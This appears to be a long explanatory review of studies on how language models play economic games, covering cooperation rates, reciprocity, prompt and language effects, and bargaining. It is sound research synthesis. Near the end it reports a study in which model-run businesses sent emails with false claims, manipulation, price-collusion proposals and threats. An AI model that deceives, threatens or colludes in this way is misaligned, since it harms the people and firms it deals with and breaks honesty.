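Without the tool, all six models went for the large prize as Row at least 95% of the time. In the 2001 experiment that Foster's game comes from, 96% of human subjects did the same. The models had converged on the same move, but not on the equilibrium. As Column, they differed widely from each other, choosing Left from never to almost half the time.

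In a one-time game, Top is the better choice for Row if the chance that Column plays Left is more than one in eight, so always choosing Top isn't necessarily a mistake. Against Nemotron as Column, it would earn Row about $43 on average. But if Gemini 3.8 Flash played its own copy, Row would earn only about $10, because Column would always choose Right. In the replies that Foster read, Gemini as Row usually predicted that Column would choose Left often enough to make Top the better choice. As Column, it predicted that Row would choose Top and therefore chose Right, which contradicts its prediction as Row.

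### Does more reasoning help?

Reasoning made the three open models more alike as Row and less alike as Column. As Row, they chose Top 55% to 97% of the time without reasoning and 97% to almost 100% of the time with it. As Column, they chose Left 29% to 54% of the time without reasoning and 2% to 47% of the time with it.

The models often calculated the equilibrium correctly. They did so in all 28 replies that Foster read from Gemma and Qwen, then chose a single action. In one reply, Gemma wrote that it would be flipping a coin in equilibrium, then continued, "But since I have to pick one," and chose Top. *Failure to Mix* (2025) had already found this gap between working out a mixed strategy and carrying it out.

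Average frequencies can hide a model's bias toward the first action listed. When the large prize was only twice the smallest, Gemma chose Top exactly half the time as Row, which matches the theoretical prediction, but only because it picked whichever action came first in the prompt in all 1,440 replies.

Raising the temperature doesn't solve this. Foster varied it for the open models with reasoning off. Their answers became less consistent as it rose, but the extra randomness pushed choices towards one half whatever the right probability was. In the game above, where the correct rate for Left is 12.5%, Gemma chose Left 28.1% of the time at the lowest temperature and 31.7% at the highest usable one.

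In a separate task, Foster told the models which probabilities to use. With reasoning on and no tool, Gemma and Qwen always chose the more likely action when the probabilities were unequal. When the probabilities were equal and the models could see their earlier choices, most of them alternated. All 48 of Gemma's ten-choice sequences contained exactly five of each action, whereas coin flips would produce much more varied splits.

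All six models followed the stated probabilities closely when they used the random number tool. In the game, they had to decide whether to use it. Haiku used the tool in 99% of its decisions and came close to equilibrium. Gemma used it 98% of the time when the large prize was twice the smallest, but in just 21 of 1,440 decisions as Row when the large prize was eight times the smallest.

The tool therefore made most models less exploitable but also less alike as Row. The share of Top choices ranged from 53% to 99% across models with the tool, compared with 95% to almost 100% without it.

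### Are models alike because they share a shortcut?

Economists classify some players by how many steps ahead they reason. A level-1 player assumes that its opponent chooses at random, and it picks the best response to that. In Foster's game, a level-1 Row expects $45 from Top and $15 from Bottom, so it chooses Top. Players who share this shortcut will make the same choice without finding the equilibrium.

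In *The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models*, Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea (2026) looked for such patterns in four older open models. The models played all 144 possible games in which two players have two actions each and rank the four outcomes without ties. Two versions of Qwen2.5 and one of Llama 3.1 behaved much like human subjects, close to level 1. GPT-OSS, a reasoning model, was at about level 2 and chose the action that theory recommends more consistently. Because the study included only one reasoning model, it can't show whether strong reasoners converge, but it does show that weaker models can resemble one another too.

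Similar choices also don't prove that models reason in the same way. The two versions of Qwen2.5 chose almost identically. But after the researchers controlled for the payoffs themselves, an internal signal of how strongly the payoffs favored an action helped predict only one version's choices.

### What carries over to bargaining?

Shadarevian and colleagues tested six new games, including a negotiation over a contract with four terms. The models' own earnings in the negotiation closely followed their ratings from the card games, with a rank correlation of 0.82. Those ratings correlated less strongly with the total value created, at 0.54. With one exception, only the five weaker models accepted deals that were worse for them than walking away.

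Skill at zero-sum games therefore seems to help a model avoid bad deals and take more from a weaker opponent. But how two equally strong models divide a surplus still depends on what each expects the other to accept.

The study by Ferraz and colleagues included 18 games with two equilibria, where players have to coordinate on one. Two copies of GPT-OSS did so only 44% to 56% of the time, about the 50% that two players would reach by flipping coins. Affonso found a similar divide across 38 games, with models converging in competitive games but diverging on cooperation.

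## Why do models differ so much in how they cooperate?

Language models probably cooperate to different degrees because training has given them different goals and expectations, not because some of them reason badly. The differences are too large to be chance, and giving the models more time to think barely changes them. But the differences are characteristic of individual models more than of providers. Between 2025 and 2026, Google's and OpenAI's models swapped places in how cooperative they were, and later versions partly reversed the change.

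### Tit-for-tat and grim trigger

Most of the evidence comes from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, usually with payoffs of 3 each if both players cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 5 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator if only one defects.

Tit-for-tat is a strategy that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. Grim trigger cooperates until the opponent defects once, then defects for the rest of the game. If the opponent defects only in round 3, tit-for-tat defects only in round 4, while grim trigger defects in every round from round 4 on.

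Whether these threats work depends on how the game ends. A player who defects against grim trigger gains 2 points at once but loses 2 points in every later round. If the game has a 10% chance of ending after each round, nine more rounds follow on average, so the expected loss is 18 points. If the chance is 75%, only a third of a round follows on average, so the expected loss is 0.67 points and defecting is the better choice. If both players know that a round is the last, defecting in it leads to no later loss.

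### Three profiles from 2025

Payne and Alloui-Cros ran seven tournaments of games with random endings, in which language models made almost 32,000 decisions. Most tournaments began with 24 players: two copies each of ten classic strategies and two language models. In each of five phases, every player played every other, and strategies that scored well got more copies in the next phase. The models' prompt included the probability that the game would end and an instruction to maximize their total score.

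These are the cooperation rates for the more advanced models, all of which were small even then:

| Chance of ending after each round | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 85.2% | 87.6% | – |
| 25% | 76.8% | 87.1% | – |
| 75% | 2.2% | 95.7% | – |
| 10%, with all three models competing | 92.5% | 95.7% | 95.8% |

Payne and Alloui-Cros describe Gemini as ruthless, OpenAI's models as too trusting, and Claude as the most forgiving. Gemini's reputation depends heavily on the tournament with a 75% chance of ending, where defection was the right choice. In that tournament, Gemini grew from 2 copies to 16, and GPT-4o mini was extinct by the third phase. Their average scores were almost equal, at 2.21 and 2.17 points per move, but the selection rule magnified small differences. Each core condition was also run only once, so the extinction is a single observation.

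The models' responses to exploitation distinguish them better than their average cooperation rates do. When all three competed, Claude cooperated 63% of the time in the round after its opponent had exploited it, compared with 47% for GPT-4o mini and 9% for Gemini. These rates depend on which opponents the models face. GPT-4o mini's rate was only 16% in the ordinary tournament with the same 10% chance of ending, though it was still more forgiving than Gemini 2.5 Flash in every tournament they both played.

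### Close on coordination, far apart on cooperation

In 2026, Affonso tested far more models and games, collecting 826,990 decisions from 25 models by seven developers across 38 games. To compare how much the models varied, the study uses the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. If scores average 0.75 and typically differ from that by 0.045, the coefficient is 0.06.

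Affonso found that coefficient for coordination, measured by how often players made matching choices. The coefficient for strategic depth, which covers tasks such as guessing how many steps ahead others will reason, was 0.11. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

The 48-fold difference that Affonso reports is so large mainly because GPT-5 Nano's cooperation rate is close to zero. If the model had cooperated 3% of the time, the ratio would have been 24. The coefficient of variation is a fairer comparison. For the 25 published cooperation rates it is about 0.52, still roughly five times the value for strategic depth and nine times the value for coordination.

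The contrast with coordination may be somewhat exaggerated. One of the six coordination games is matching pennies, in which two unpredictable players will match about half the time regardless of their other tendencies. This makes the models' coordination scores more similar.

The cooperation rate is also an average over ten games: four versions of the prisoner's dilemma, three games in which players contribute to a common pool, and three about a shared resource, a shared restaurant bill and a crowded bar. Constant cooperation isn't always best, even for the pair. In the harshest version of the dilemma, a lone defector gets 7 points, so two players who took turns defecting would average 3.5 points a round, compared with 3 if they always cooperated.

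Cooperation rates vary about as much among the stronger models as among the others. The standard deviation is about 17 percentage points for the nine larger models and 16 points for the remaining sixteen models, most of which are small.

Extended reasoning doesn't seem to raise cooperation either. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.8% of the time without it and 39.3% with it, while Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time without it and 26.5% with it. Reasoning did raise both models' scores for strategic depth. If low or high cooperation were mostly a mistake, we would expect extra reasoning to change it too.

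A cooperative model isn't necessarily a soft bargainer. Affonso concludes that the two traits are unrelated, because demands in bargaining games between models fell between 32% and 51% whatever the models' cooperation rates. But in the same study, Anthropic's models demanded 32% to 41% in the Nash demand game, and OpenAI's newest models demanded more. The two traits therefore seem somewhat related, at least when comparing these two groups.

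### Why would anyone cooperate in the last round?

In most of Affonso's games, the prompt stated that the models would play exactly ten rounds with the same player. This known endpoint rules out the many equilibria of endless games, and by backward induction, players should defect in every round.

The benchmark applies only if the players know which round is last. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) corrects an earlier version that compared models with this benchmark. Every game lasted 15 rounds, but the prompts didn't include that number, so the models' steady cooperation rate of about 90% could have been rational.

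The models that Affonso tested did know, and they still behaved very differently:

| Model | Cooperation in round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100.0% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100.0% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 54.1% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.5% | 30.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

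Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57% of the time in the last round. Across all rounds, it cooperated 93% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after its opponent had defected, so its last-round rate mostly reflects how many of its opponents were still cooperating. Unusually, the model treated round 10, the last round, like any other.

Defecting only in round 10, as Gemini 3 Pro did, can be the best choice. Against an opponent who plays tit-for-tat for ten rounds, a player who always cooperates scores 30. Cooperating for nine rounds and then defecting scores 27 + 5 = 32, defecting from round 9 scores 24 + 5 + 1 = 30, and defecting throughout scores 14. The totals are the same against grim trigger. A player who believes the opponent will reciprocate should therefore cooperate until the last round and then defect.

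Such beliefs can make cooperation rational even between two selfish players. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) assumes that one player sees a small chance that the other can only play tit-for-tat. If the other player is selfish, defecting early reveals this, and both then defect until the end. The selfish player therefore does better by imitating tit-for-tat until late in the game. The paper proves that the number of rounds in which either player defects stays below a fixed limit, however long the game is.

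Affonso compares Gemini 3 Pro's play to this kind of reputation-building. That goes further than the evidence, because Gemini 3 Pro played only against fixed programs, which have no beliefs about their opponent to manipulate. The game was also short, and with these payoffs and a 10% chance that the other player is the tit-for-tat type, the theorem guarantees the imitation only while more than 62 rounds remain. Kreps and colleagues note that their limits are loose, so cooperation could be rational in shorter games. But a simple belief that opponents reciprocate is enough to explain what Gemini did.

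Reputation can't explain cooperation in round 10, because there is no later round in which a good reputation could help. A different goal can explain it. Kreps and colleagues also consider players who enjoy mutual cooperation enough to prefer it to exploiting a partner. With the usual payoffs, betraying a cooperator in the last round gains 2 points, so a player who would give up more than 2 points to avoid the betrayal will cooperate. This fits Claude Opus 4.6, which cooperated with cooperators and rarely with defectors. In their written reasoning, Anthropic's models also mentioned fairness and mutual benefit two to three times as often as other models, though such text may not reveal what drove the choice.

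Affonso acknowledges that Claude may instead be returning cooperation out of habit, without considering that the game is about to end. Weaker models do seem to overlook the end of a game. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter model kept contributing its usual amount in the final round at every temperature but one, even though the prompt identified that round as the last. To distinguish a goal from a habit, a researcher could raise the reward for defecting only in round 10. A model with a limited aversion to betrayal should defect once the reward is large enough, while a model that ignores the ending shouldn't react to the change.

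The prompts may also have left the goal unspecified. Affonso planned versions with explicit goals but did not run them at scale, so we don't know whether Claude would still cooperate in round 10 if told to care only about its own points.

### The same average with a different ending

*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) suggests that misunderstanding the payoffs does not explain the difference at the end. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 each played 180 games of 20 rounds against scripted opponents. Half the opponents were generous, and half were extortionate, cooperating just enough to keep the other side interested. Each opponent also had a reputation, and the models saw a picture of its face after every round.

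The three models had almost the same average cooperation rate (57% for Claude, 52% for Gemini and 54% for GPT-5.2), while their predecessors ranged from 43% for GPT-4o to 57% for Claude 3.5. But in the last round against generous opponents, Claude always cooperated and GPT-5.2 always defected. Gemini always cooperated if the opponent had a good reputation. If the opponent had a bad one, it cooperated more often when the opponent's expressions had been friendly.

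All three models also played a version of the game in which cooperating is better for a player whatever the opponent does. They cooperated every time, while the older models did so only about 60% of the time, so the newer models could identify when cooperating gave the higher payoff. Choosing to defect in the last round takes only the same kind of comparison between two payoffs. Claude's choice is therefore more likely to come from a different goal than from a mistake, although the test didn't check whether Claude recognized that the round was the last.

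Gemini's results in de Melo and colleagues' experiment conflict with Affonso's, where Gemini 3 Pro never cooperated in the last round of any of 61 games. The two experiments used different payoffs and game lengths, and only de Melo's gave the opponents reputations and faces. Whatever the reason, last-round defection doesn't seem to be a fixed trait of Gemini 3, whereas the newer Claude models cooperated in the last round in both experiments.

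Claude's behavior is unusual by human standards too. *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017) combined data from five earlier experiments with a new one. In these experiments, people learned to cooperate with cooperators up to a certain round and then defect, and that round moved earlier as they gained experience. In most versions of the game, last-round cooperation was close to zero or soon fell to a low level. Gemini 3 Pro's pattern resembles that of people who have played many times.

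### What happens after an opponent defects?

Affonso also sorted the models by how often they cooperated after each of the opponent's moves:

| Model | After cooperation | After defection | Affonso's label |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | Strict reciprocator |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% | Grudge-holder |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% | Strict reciprocator |
| GPT-5.3 | 34.0% | 1.8% | Weak reciprocator |
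| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | Unconditional defector |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% | Anti-reciprocator |

GPT-5 Nano defected almost regardless of what its opponent had done, so its policy is clearly different from Claude Opus 4.6's. Llama's pattern is stranger, because it cooperated more often after its opponent defected. An opponent could therefore get more cooperation from Llama by defecting.

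The distinction between strict reciprocators and grudge-holders is much less convincing. It depends on whether a model cooperates more than 3% of the time after a defection. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in about 8 of 179 choices and Gemini 3 Pro in about 5 of 181, which puts them on opposite sides of the threshold. GPT-4.1 also falls below 3%, so by the study's rule it should be a grudge-holder.

The measure couldn't identify a grudge even with more data. Affonso likens the grudge-holders to grim trigger, but both grim trigger and tit-for-tat always defect right after a defection. They differ only once the opponent cooperates again. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated less often than Claude Opus 4.6 after an opponent's cooperation, but much of that gap comes from Gemini's defections in round 10, the last round. If its opponents cooperated about equally often in every round, Gemini's rate of cooperation after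 an opponent's cooperation was about 87% before the last round.

### Did the models face the same opponents?

The most and least cooperative models took part in different experiments. Sixteen models, most of them small, played one another, copies of themselves and fixed programs, with five trials for each combination. Nine larger models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, played only the fixed programs, with one trial each. The larger models' cooperation rates therefore have wide margins of error, about 8 points either way for Claude Opus 4.6.

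The opponents also treated the models differently. They had cooperated before 72% of Claude Opus 4.6's decisions, 50% of Claude Haiku 4.5's and 31% of GPT-5 Nano's. The models partly caused these differences, since an opponent playing tit-for-tat defects after a model defects. But a model that returns cooperation will also look less cooperative if it happens to meet more defectors.

After the first round, Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated about 37% of the time, compared with 68% for Claude Opus 4.6. If Haiku's opponents had cooperated as often as Opus's did, and Haiku had responded to them in the same way as before, its rate would have been about 51%. The opponents' behavior could therefore account for almost half of the gap. Affonso suggests that Anthropic's training makes its more capable models more cooperative, but the effect of training may be much smaller than the published rates suggest.

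The two extremes differ even on the first move, which an opponent's behavior can't influence. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 100% of first rounds and GPT-5 Nano in 2.4%. The mix of games may also have differed, because the programs included 13 opponents for the prisoner's dilemma and fewer for most other games. But that can't explain GPT-5 Nano's first-round rate, which is too low for it to have cooperated much in any game.

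### Does a new version keep its predecessor's habits?

Two models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, appear in both the 2025 tournaments and Affonso's study. GPT-4o mini cooperated more in both, with a rate of 50.3% against Gemini's 28.5% in the newer results. It was also more willing to cooperate after a defection. This is some evidence that a difference between two models can persist when the prompts, opponents and ending rule change.

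The providers changed places because of their newer models. These are the cooperation rates within each line, from the oldest version to the newest:

| Model line | Cooperation rates |
|---|---|
| GPT, Mini | 50.3% (4o), 38.5% (4.1), 6.3% (5) |
| GPT, Nano | 15.1% (4.1), 1.5% (5) |
| GPT, larger models | 53.7% (4.1), 23.0% (5.3), 48.4% (5.4) |
| Gemini, Flash | 8.3% (2.0), 28.5% (2.5), 56.8% (3) |
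| Gemini, Pro | 56.2% (3), 35.7% (3.1) |
| Claude, Sonnet | 69.0% (4.5), 70.9% (4.6) |
| Claude, Opus | 70.4% (4.5), 71.5% (4.6) |

Affonso describes a 33-fold decline in cooperation at OpenAI, from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Nano. This comparison mixes generation with size, because Nano models are smaller than Mini models. Comparing Mini with Mini gives an eightfold decline, which is still large. Affonso also warns that a firm upgrading from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini would get a model that defects 33 times as often. But the published defection rates are 49.7% for the old model and 93.7% for the new one, so the new model defects slightly less than twice as often.

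Cooperation did not decline steadily across OpenAI's larger models. GPT-5.3 was much less cooperative than GPT-4.1, but GPT-5.4 returned to 48.4%, close enough to GPT-4.1 that the difference could be chance. Google's rise in cooperation is easier to interpret because the three Flash models all faced the same kinds of opponents. But Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated about 20 points less than Gemini 3 Pro, more than the margins of error can easily explain.

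Anthropic's models look the most stable, but each comparison covers only the short interval from version 4.5 to 4.6. Over a longer period, Claude's profile also changed. In the 2025 study, Claude 3 Haiku usually cooperated again after its opponent had exploited it, whereas Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated only 5% of the time after a defection. The two studies define the measure slightly differently, but not enough to explain such a large gap.

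### Is the provider the cause?

A model's provider helps predict how cooperative it is mainly because Anthropic's models differ from the others. Affonso calls the provider the dominant predictor, and across the 20 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, it accounts for about 36% of the variation in the published cooperation rates. Without Anthropic's six models, it accounts for about 2%, less than dividing the remaining models at random would usually produce.

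The models' written reasoning gives a similar result. Affonso represented each of 41,520 pieces of reasoning by the words it contained and calculated an average position for each model. A silhouette score compares a model's average distance from its provider's other models with its average distance from other providers' models. If those distances are 0.2 and 0.4, the score is (0.4 − 0.2)/0.4 = 0.5. A score near 1 means a provider's models form a tight group, and a negative score means a model is closer to other providers' models than to its own provider's.

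The overall score was 0.001, so wording in general has almost no relation to the provider. Anthropic's models averaged 0.48 and OpenAI's −0.60. When Affonso removed Anthropic's models, models from different providers were no further apart than models from the same provider.

Affonso suggests that Anthropic's training method, which teaches models to follow written principles, may give them a more consistent character. Timing could also explain the cluster, since models built within a few months of each other might well be alike, whoever trains them. Anthropic's six entries all come from versions 4.5 and 4.6, and two of them are the same model with extended reasoning on and off, while OpenAI's eight range from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5.4.

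A test with a different method also found large differences within one provider. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) asked four models to write complete strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, some aggressive, some cooperative and some neutral. Each simulation started with four players of each kind and ran until one kind had taken over. With the standard prompt, aggressive strategies took over in 14% of the simulations for Gemini 3.1 Pro but 2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is from the same provider. The figure was also 2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Mini, which come from two other providers.

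Zúñiga Bolívar still calls the provider the strongest correlate of the results across all conditions, but warns against treating it as the cause. Each provider's model also turned its own strategies into code, so differences in programming skill could look like differences in character. The test also doesn't measure a model's own tendency to cooperate, since the prompt told it which attitude to adopt. The neutral strategies are a better guide to a model's default. In games between neutral strategies, those from Claude and both Gemini models cooperated at least 99.9% of the time and those from GPT-5.4 Mini 88% of the time, a far smaller spread than Affonso found when models chose one move at a time.

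## Can prompts, languages, updates or training change a signature?

Prompts, languages, updates and training can all change how a model plays, sometimes by more than models usually differ from one another. Some differences between models persist across settings, so part of a signature belongs to the model itself. The rest depends on how the model responds to a particular prompt or language, and can disappear when the prompt or language changes.

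### The same game in other units and languages

Multiplying every payoff in a game by ten doesn't change the incentives, so game theory predicts that play will stay the same. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a ten-round prisoner's dilemma told as a criminal interrogation. Each player gets a penalty of 2 if both cooperate and 6 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets 10. The researchers multiplied these penalties by each of ten factors from 0.01 to 1,000 and wrote the prompt in five languages. Five models each played against copies of themselves, for a total of 10,000 games.

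Every model's cooperation rate changed with the units. Grok 4.20 cooperated 27% of the time when the penalties ranged from 0 to 0.1, and 91% of the time when they ranged from 0 to 20. Claude Haiku 4.5's rate changed much less, staying between 37% and 45%.

The largest changes came at the two smallest scales, where no penalty was above 1. At each of the other eight scales, Grok, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.4 Nano all cooperated at least 58% of the time, while Claude and Qwen3 235B cooperated at most 46%. The difference between these two groups therefore persisted across a 4,000-fold change in the payoffs.

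Language had a less predictable effect. These are average cooperation rates across all ten scales, calculated from the study's results:

| Model | English | French | Vietnamese | Chinese | Arabic |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 71% | 73% | 76% | 71% | 84% |
| Grok 4.20 | 74% | 80% | 84% | 60% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 80% | 66% | 57% | 55% | 46% |
| Qwen3 235B | 46% | 37% | 47% | 46% | 42% |
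| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41% | 43% | 24% | 57% | 42% |

GPT-5.4 Nano was the most cooperative model in English, but in Vietnamese it cooperated 27 points less than Grok. A firm that compared the two only in English would rank them in the wrong order for its Vietnamese customers.

Han and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in cooperation each factor explains. Differences between models that persist across settings account for 45%. Another 17% depends on how each model responds to the language, and 18% on how it responds to the payoff scale. Language alone explains only 1.5%, because it pushes models in different directions. Switching from English to Vietnamese, for example, lowered GPT's cooperation rate by 23 points but raised Grok's by about 10.

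These percentages depend on the models and settings the researchers chose. A narrower range of payoffs would probably make the model's own share larger. The comparison between languages is also imperfect, because the Chinese and Arabic prompts listed penalties but told the models to maximize a reward.

### One sentence about personality

The averages above hide the effect of another part of the prompt. Han and colleagues told each player either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish". The table shows how many percentage points more often a model cooperated when the prompt called it cooperative:

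| Model | Two smallest payoff scales | Eight larger scales |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −22 | +21 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | −46 | +22 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | −14 | +2 |
| Grok 4.20 | −44 | −30 |
| Qwen3 235B | −91 | −68 |

Qwen cooperated 7% of the time as a "cooperative" player and 80% of the time as a "selfish" one, so its average of 44% is far from its rate in either role. The 73-point difference is more than twice the gap between the averages of the most and least cooperative models.

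The interrogation story may explain the reversal. A cooperative suspect could be one who helps a partner in crime or one who helps the police, and Qwen and Grok may have understood the word in the second sense. If so, they were following the instruction, and the result is weak evidence of whether they favor cooperation. This ambiguity doesn't explain why Claude and Gemini reversed their responses only when the penalties were very small.

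Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* that models' biases persist even when the prompt assigns a personality. Three copies of a model played a game in which each could put 10 units into a common pool or keep them. The program multiplied the pool and divided it equally. If it doubled the pool, a contribution of 10 gave every player 6.67, leaving the contributor with a net loss of 3.33.

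When prompted to be selfish, Claude 3.5 Haiku contributed about 2% of the time, Mistral Large about 1% and GPT-4o never. The researchers interpret Claude's 2% as a prosocial tendency that persists despite the instruction. But the models differ by only about two percentage points, and the more important result is that one instruction made all three behave almost identically.

The models' contributions could differ more under the cooperative personality. GPT-4o contributed much more often in English than in Vietnamese, while Mistral Large contributed about equally often in both. This is better evidence that models can respond differently to the same personality, although the study ran each combination of model, language and multiplier at most ten times.

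Asking models to be rational doesn't reliably make them so. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025) gave older models from four providers questions psychologists use to reveal biases in people's economic decisions. Telling a model to answer as a rational investor made its answers only modestly more rational, and adding further useful information to that instruction did not reduce the biases. These were individual decisions, so the effect could be different in a negotiation.

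### The person who writes the prompt

AI agents that negotiate for different people may behave differently because their instructions differ. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson et al., 2025) isolated this effect in an international competition where every agent ran on the same model, GPT-4o-mini. The first version of the study covers 253 participants and about 120,000 negotiations. According to MIT Sloan, the published version covers more than 180,000 negotiations.

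Participants tested their prompts in practice negotiations and then submitted a final version. Each agent negotiated with every other agent over the price of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. Another language model, GPT-4.5, rated how strongly each prompt emphasized warmth.

Agents with warmer prompts reached more deals. In the rental and job negotiations, they earned fewer points per deal but more overall, because a failed negotiation earns nothing. For example, an agent that gets 45 points in 95% of its negotiations averages about 43, while one that gets 50 points in 80% averages 40. Agents with more dominant prompts claimed more value when they reached a deal.

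The differences between prompts were also stable. Simulations based on the preliminary round suggested that 100 to 200 negotiations per agent were usually enough for the same prompt to win at least 95% of repeated competitions. One model can therefore have many persistent bargaining styles, and someone who saw only the transcripts might mistake one model with two prompts for two models. But because the competition used only one model, it can't show whether the prompt or the model matters more.

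Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) also studied people who prompted agents to negotiate for them. According to *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), the agents' results varied more than those of people who negotiated directly, contrary to the prediction that delegation would make outcomes more alike. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* reports that substantial differences between the agents' owners carried over into the results.

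A wider spread may come only partly from the owners, because the models' randomness adds to it and an agent may misunderstand a vague prompt. Running each person's prompt many times would show how much of the spread between people persists across runs.

Giving every model the same prompt doesn't make them bargain alike either. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, ran 15,000 price negotiations between five models. All the prompts contained the same expert advice, including how to open aggressively and pace concessions. Yet the models' average share of the surplus ranged from 24% to 47% as buyers and from 50% to 77% as sellers. OpenAI's o3 came first in both roles. As a seller, it opened at about three times its cost, while the other four opened at about twice theirs.

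The best way to compare the effects of the prompt and the model is to randomize both in the same experiment. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) did this in 5,947 discussions about AI policy. Each agent represented a simulated person, and the group had to divide a budget among four priorities. The researchers measured a person's influence by how much the final budget overlapped with the person's preferred budget. If someone wanted a split of 40, 30, 20 and 10 and the group chose 30, 30, 20 and 20, the overlap was 90%.

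Both the prompt and the model affected how much influence people had. People had more influence if they told their agent to write longer messages or be less cooperative, or if their agent ran on Claude Opus 5. They had less influence if it ran on Mistral Large. The other three models had no reliable differences in influence, so the five models did not have five distinct signatures on this measure.

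### Does a signature belong to the provider or the version?

Anthis and colleagues repeated the experiment with five Gemini models and found a smaller spread than among the five models from different providers. This suggests models from one provider resemble each other. A study of simulated businesses seems to suggest the opposite.

*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 2,583 emails between models that ran competing vending-machine businesses for a simulated year. It counted emails as misaligned if they contained a false factual claim, manipulation, a proposal to collude on prices or a threat. 12.6% of the emails met this definition, mostly because of false claims.

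| Provider | Models | Average rate of misaligned emails | Standard deviation between models |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Anthropic | 5 | 15.2% | 12.7 points |
| Google | 4 | 11.9% | 4.6 points |
| OpenAI | 3 | 11.2% | 12.8 points |

Li and colleagues report more than four times as much variation within providers as between them. The standard deviation between models from the same provider averages 10.0 points, compared with 2.2 points between the three providers' averages.

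That ratio makes the provider look less important than the data justify. Averages vary less than individual models because high and low rates partly cancel out. Even if the provider had no effect, averages of three to five such models would typically differ by about 5 points. The observed difference of 2.2 points is smaller, so there is no sign of a provider effect, but with only three providers the study could easily miss one.

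Chance also adds to the differences within providers. One model sent only 21 emails, so one more misaligned email would raise its rate by almost 5 percentage points. A model's situation matters too. For example, the odds of a misaligned email were 1.65 times as high if the sender had recently received one from the same business.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Google's models were also the most alike in Li and colleagues' study, with less than half the spread of Anthropic's or OpenAI's. Anthis and colleagues tested only Google's models for similarity within a provider, so their result may not apply to other companies. The studies also measured different behavior. Two models could be equally persuasive in a policy discussion but differ in how often they make false claims about a payment.

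A set that includes small and large models, or several generations, will usually vary more than a set of closely related models. If a study tests only one model per provider, every difference between versions will look like a difference between providers.

In most of the evidence on bargaining and economic decisions, a model's version matters more than its provider. In Bergemann and colleagues' negotiations, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 45% of the surplus as a buyer and Gemini 2.5 Flash got 24%. That 21-point gap is much larger than the 6-point gap between the average for Google's two models and the average for OpenAI's two. Cooperation rates also changed sharply across versions in Affonso's study.

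An update can change how a model responds to the same sentence. Han and colleagues also tested Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the version before 3.5. Calling the model cooperative in the prompt raised its cooperation rate by 55 to 71 points at every payoff scale. In its successor, this raised the rate by only about 22 points at the larger scales and lowered it at the smallest two.

Newer or larger models can make fewer mistakes about probability while their preferences move further from the textbook standard. Bini and colleagues asked ten questions about beliefs, for which probability theory gives a correct answer. Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two correctly, the newer but small Gemini 1.5 Flash five, and the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro all ten. On six questions about preferences, such as attitudes to risk, newer and larger models gave more answers that matched typical human biases. Claude 2 gave one such answer,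 Claude 3 Haiku three and Claude 3 Opus four.

A signature may also change without any change in the model's name. Han and colleagues accessed some models by names that included a release date and others by names that did not. A provider can switch an undated name to a new version, so a firm that relies on an old test should check which version it is using.

### How training changed a bargainer twice

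Bergemann and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that training can create or remove a bargaining style. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, to negotiate the prices of products from Craigslist and Amazon listings.

In the first stage, Qwen imitated DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. The researchers had DeepSeek negotiate with copies of itself, filtered the transcripts, and split each one into one example per turn. Each example contained the negotiation so far and DeepSeek's next move, which Qwen learned to reproduce. The researchers hid DeepSeek's earlier private reasoning from the negotiation history, so Qwen had to respond to the visible offers and messages.

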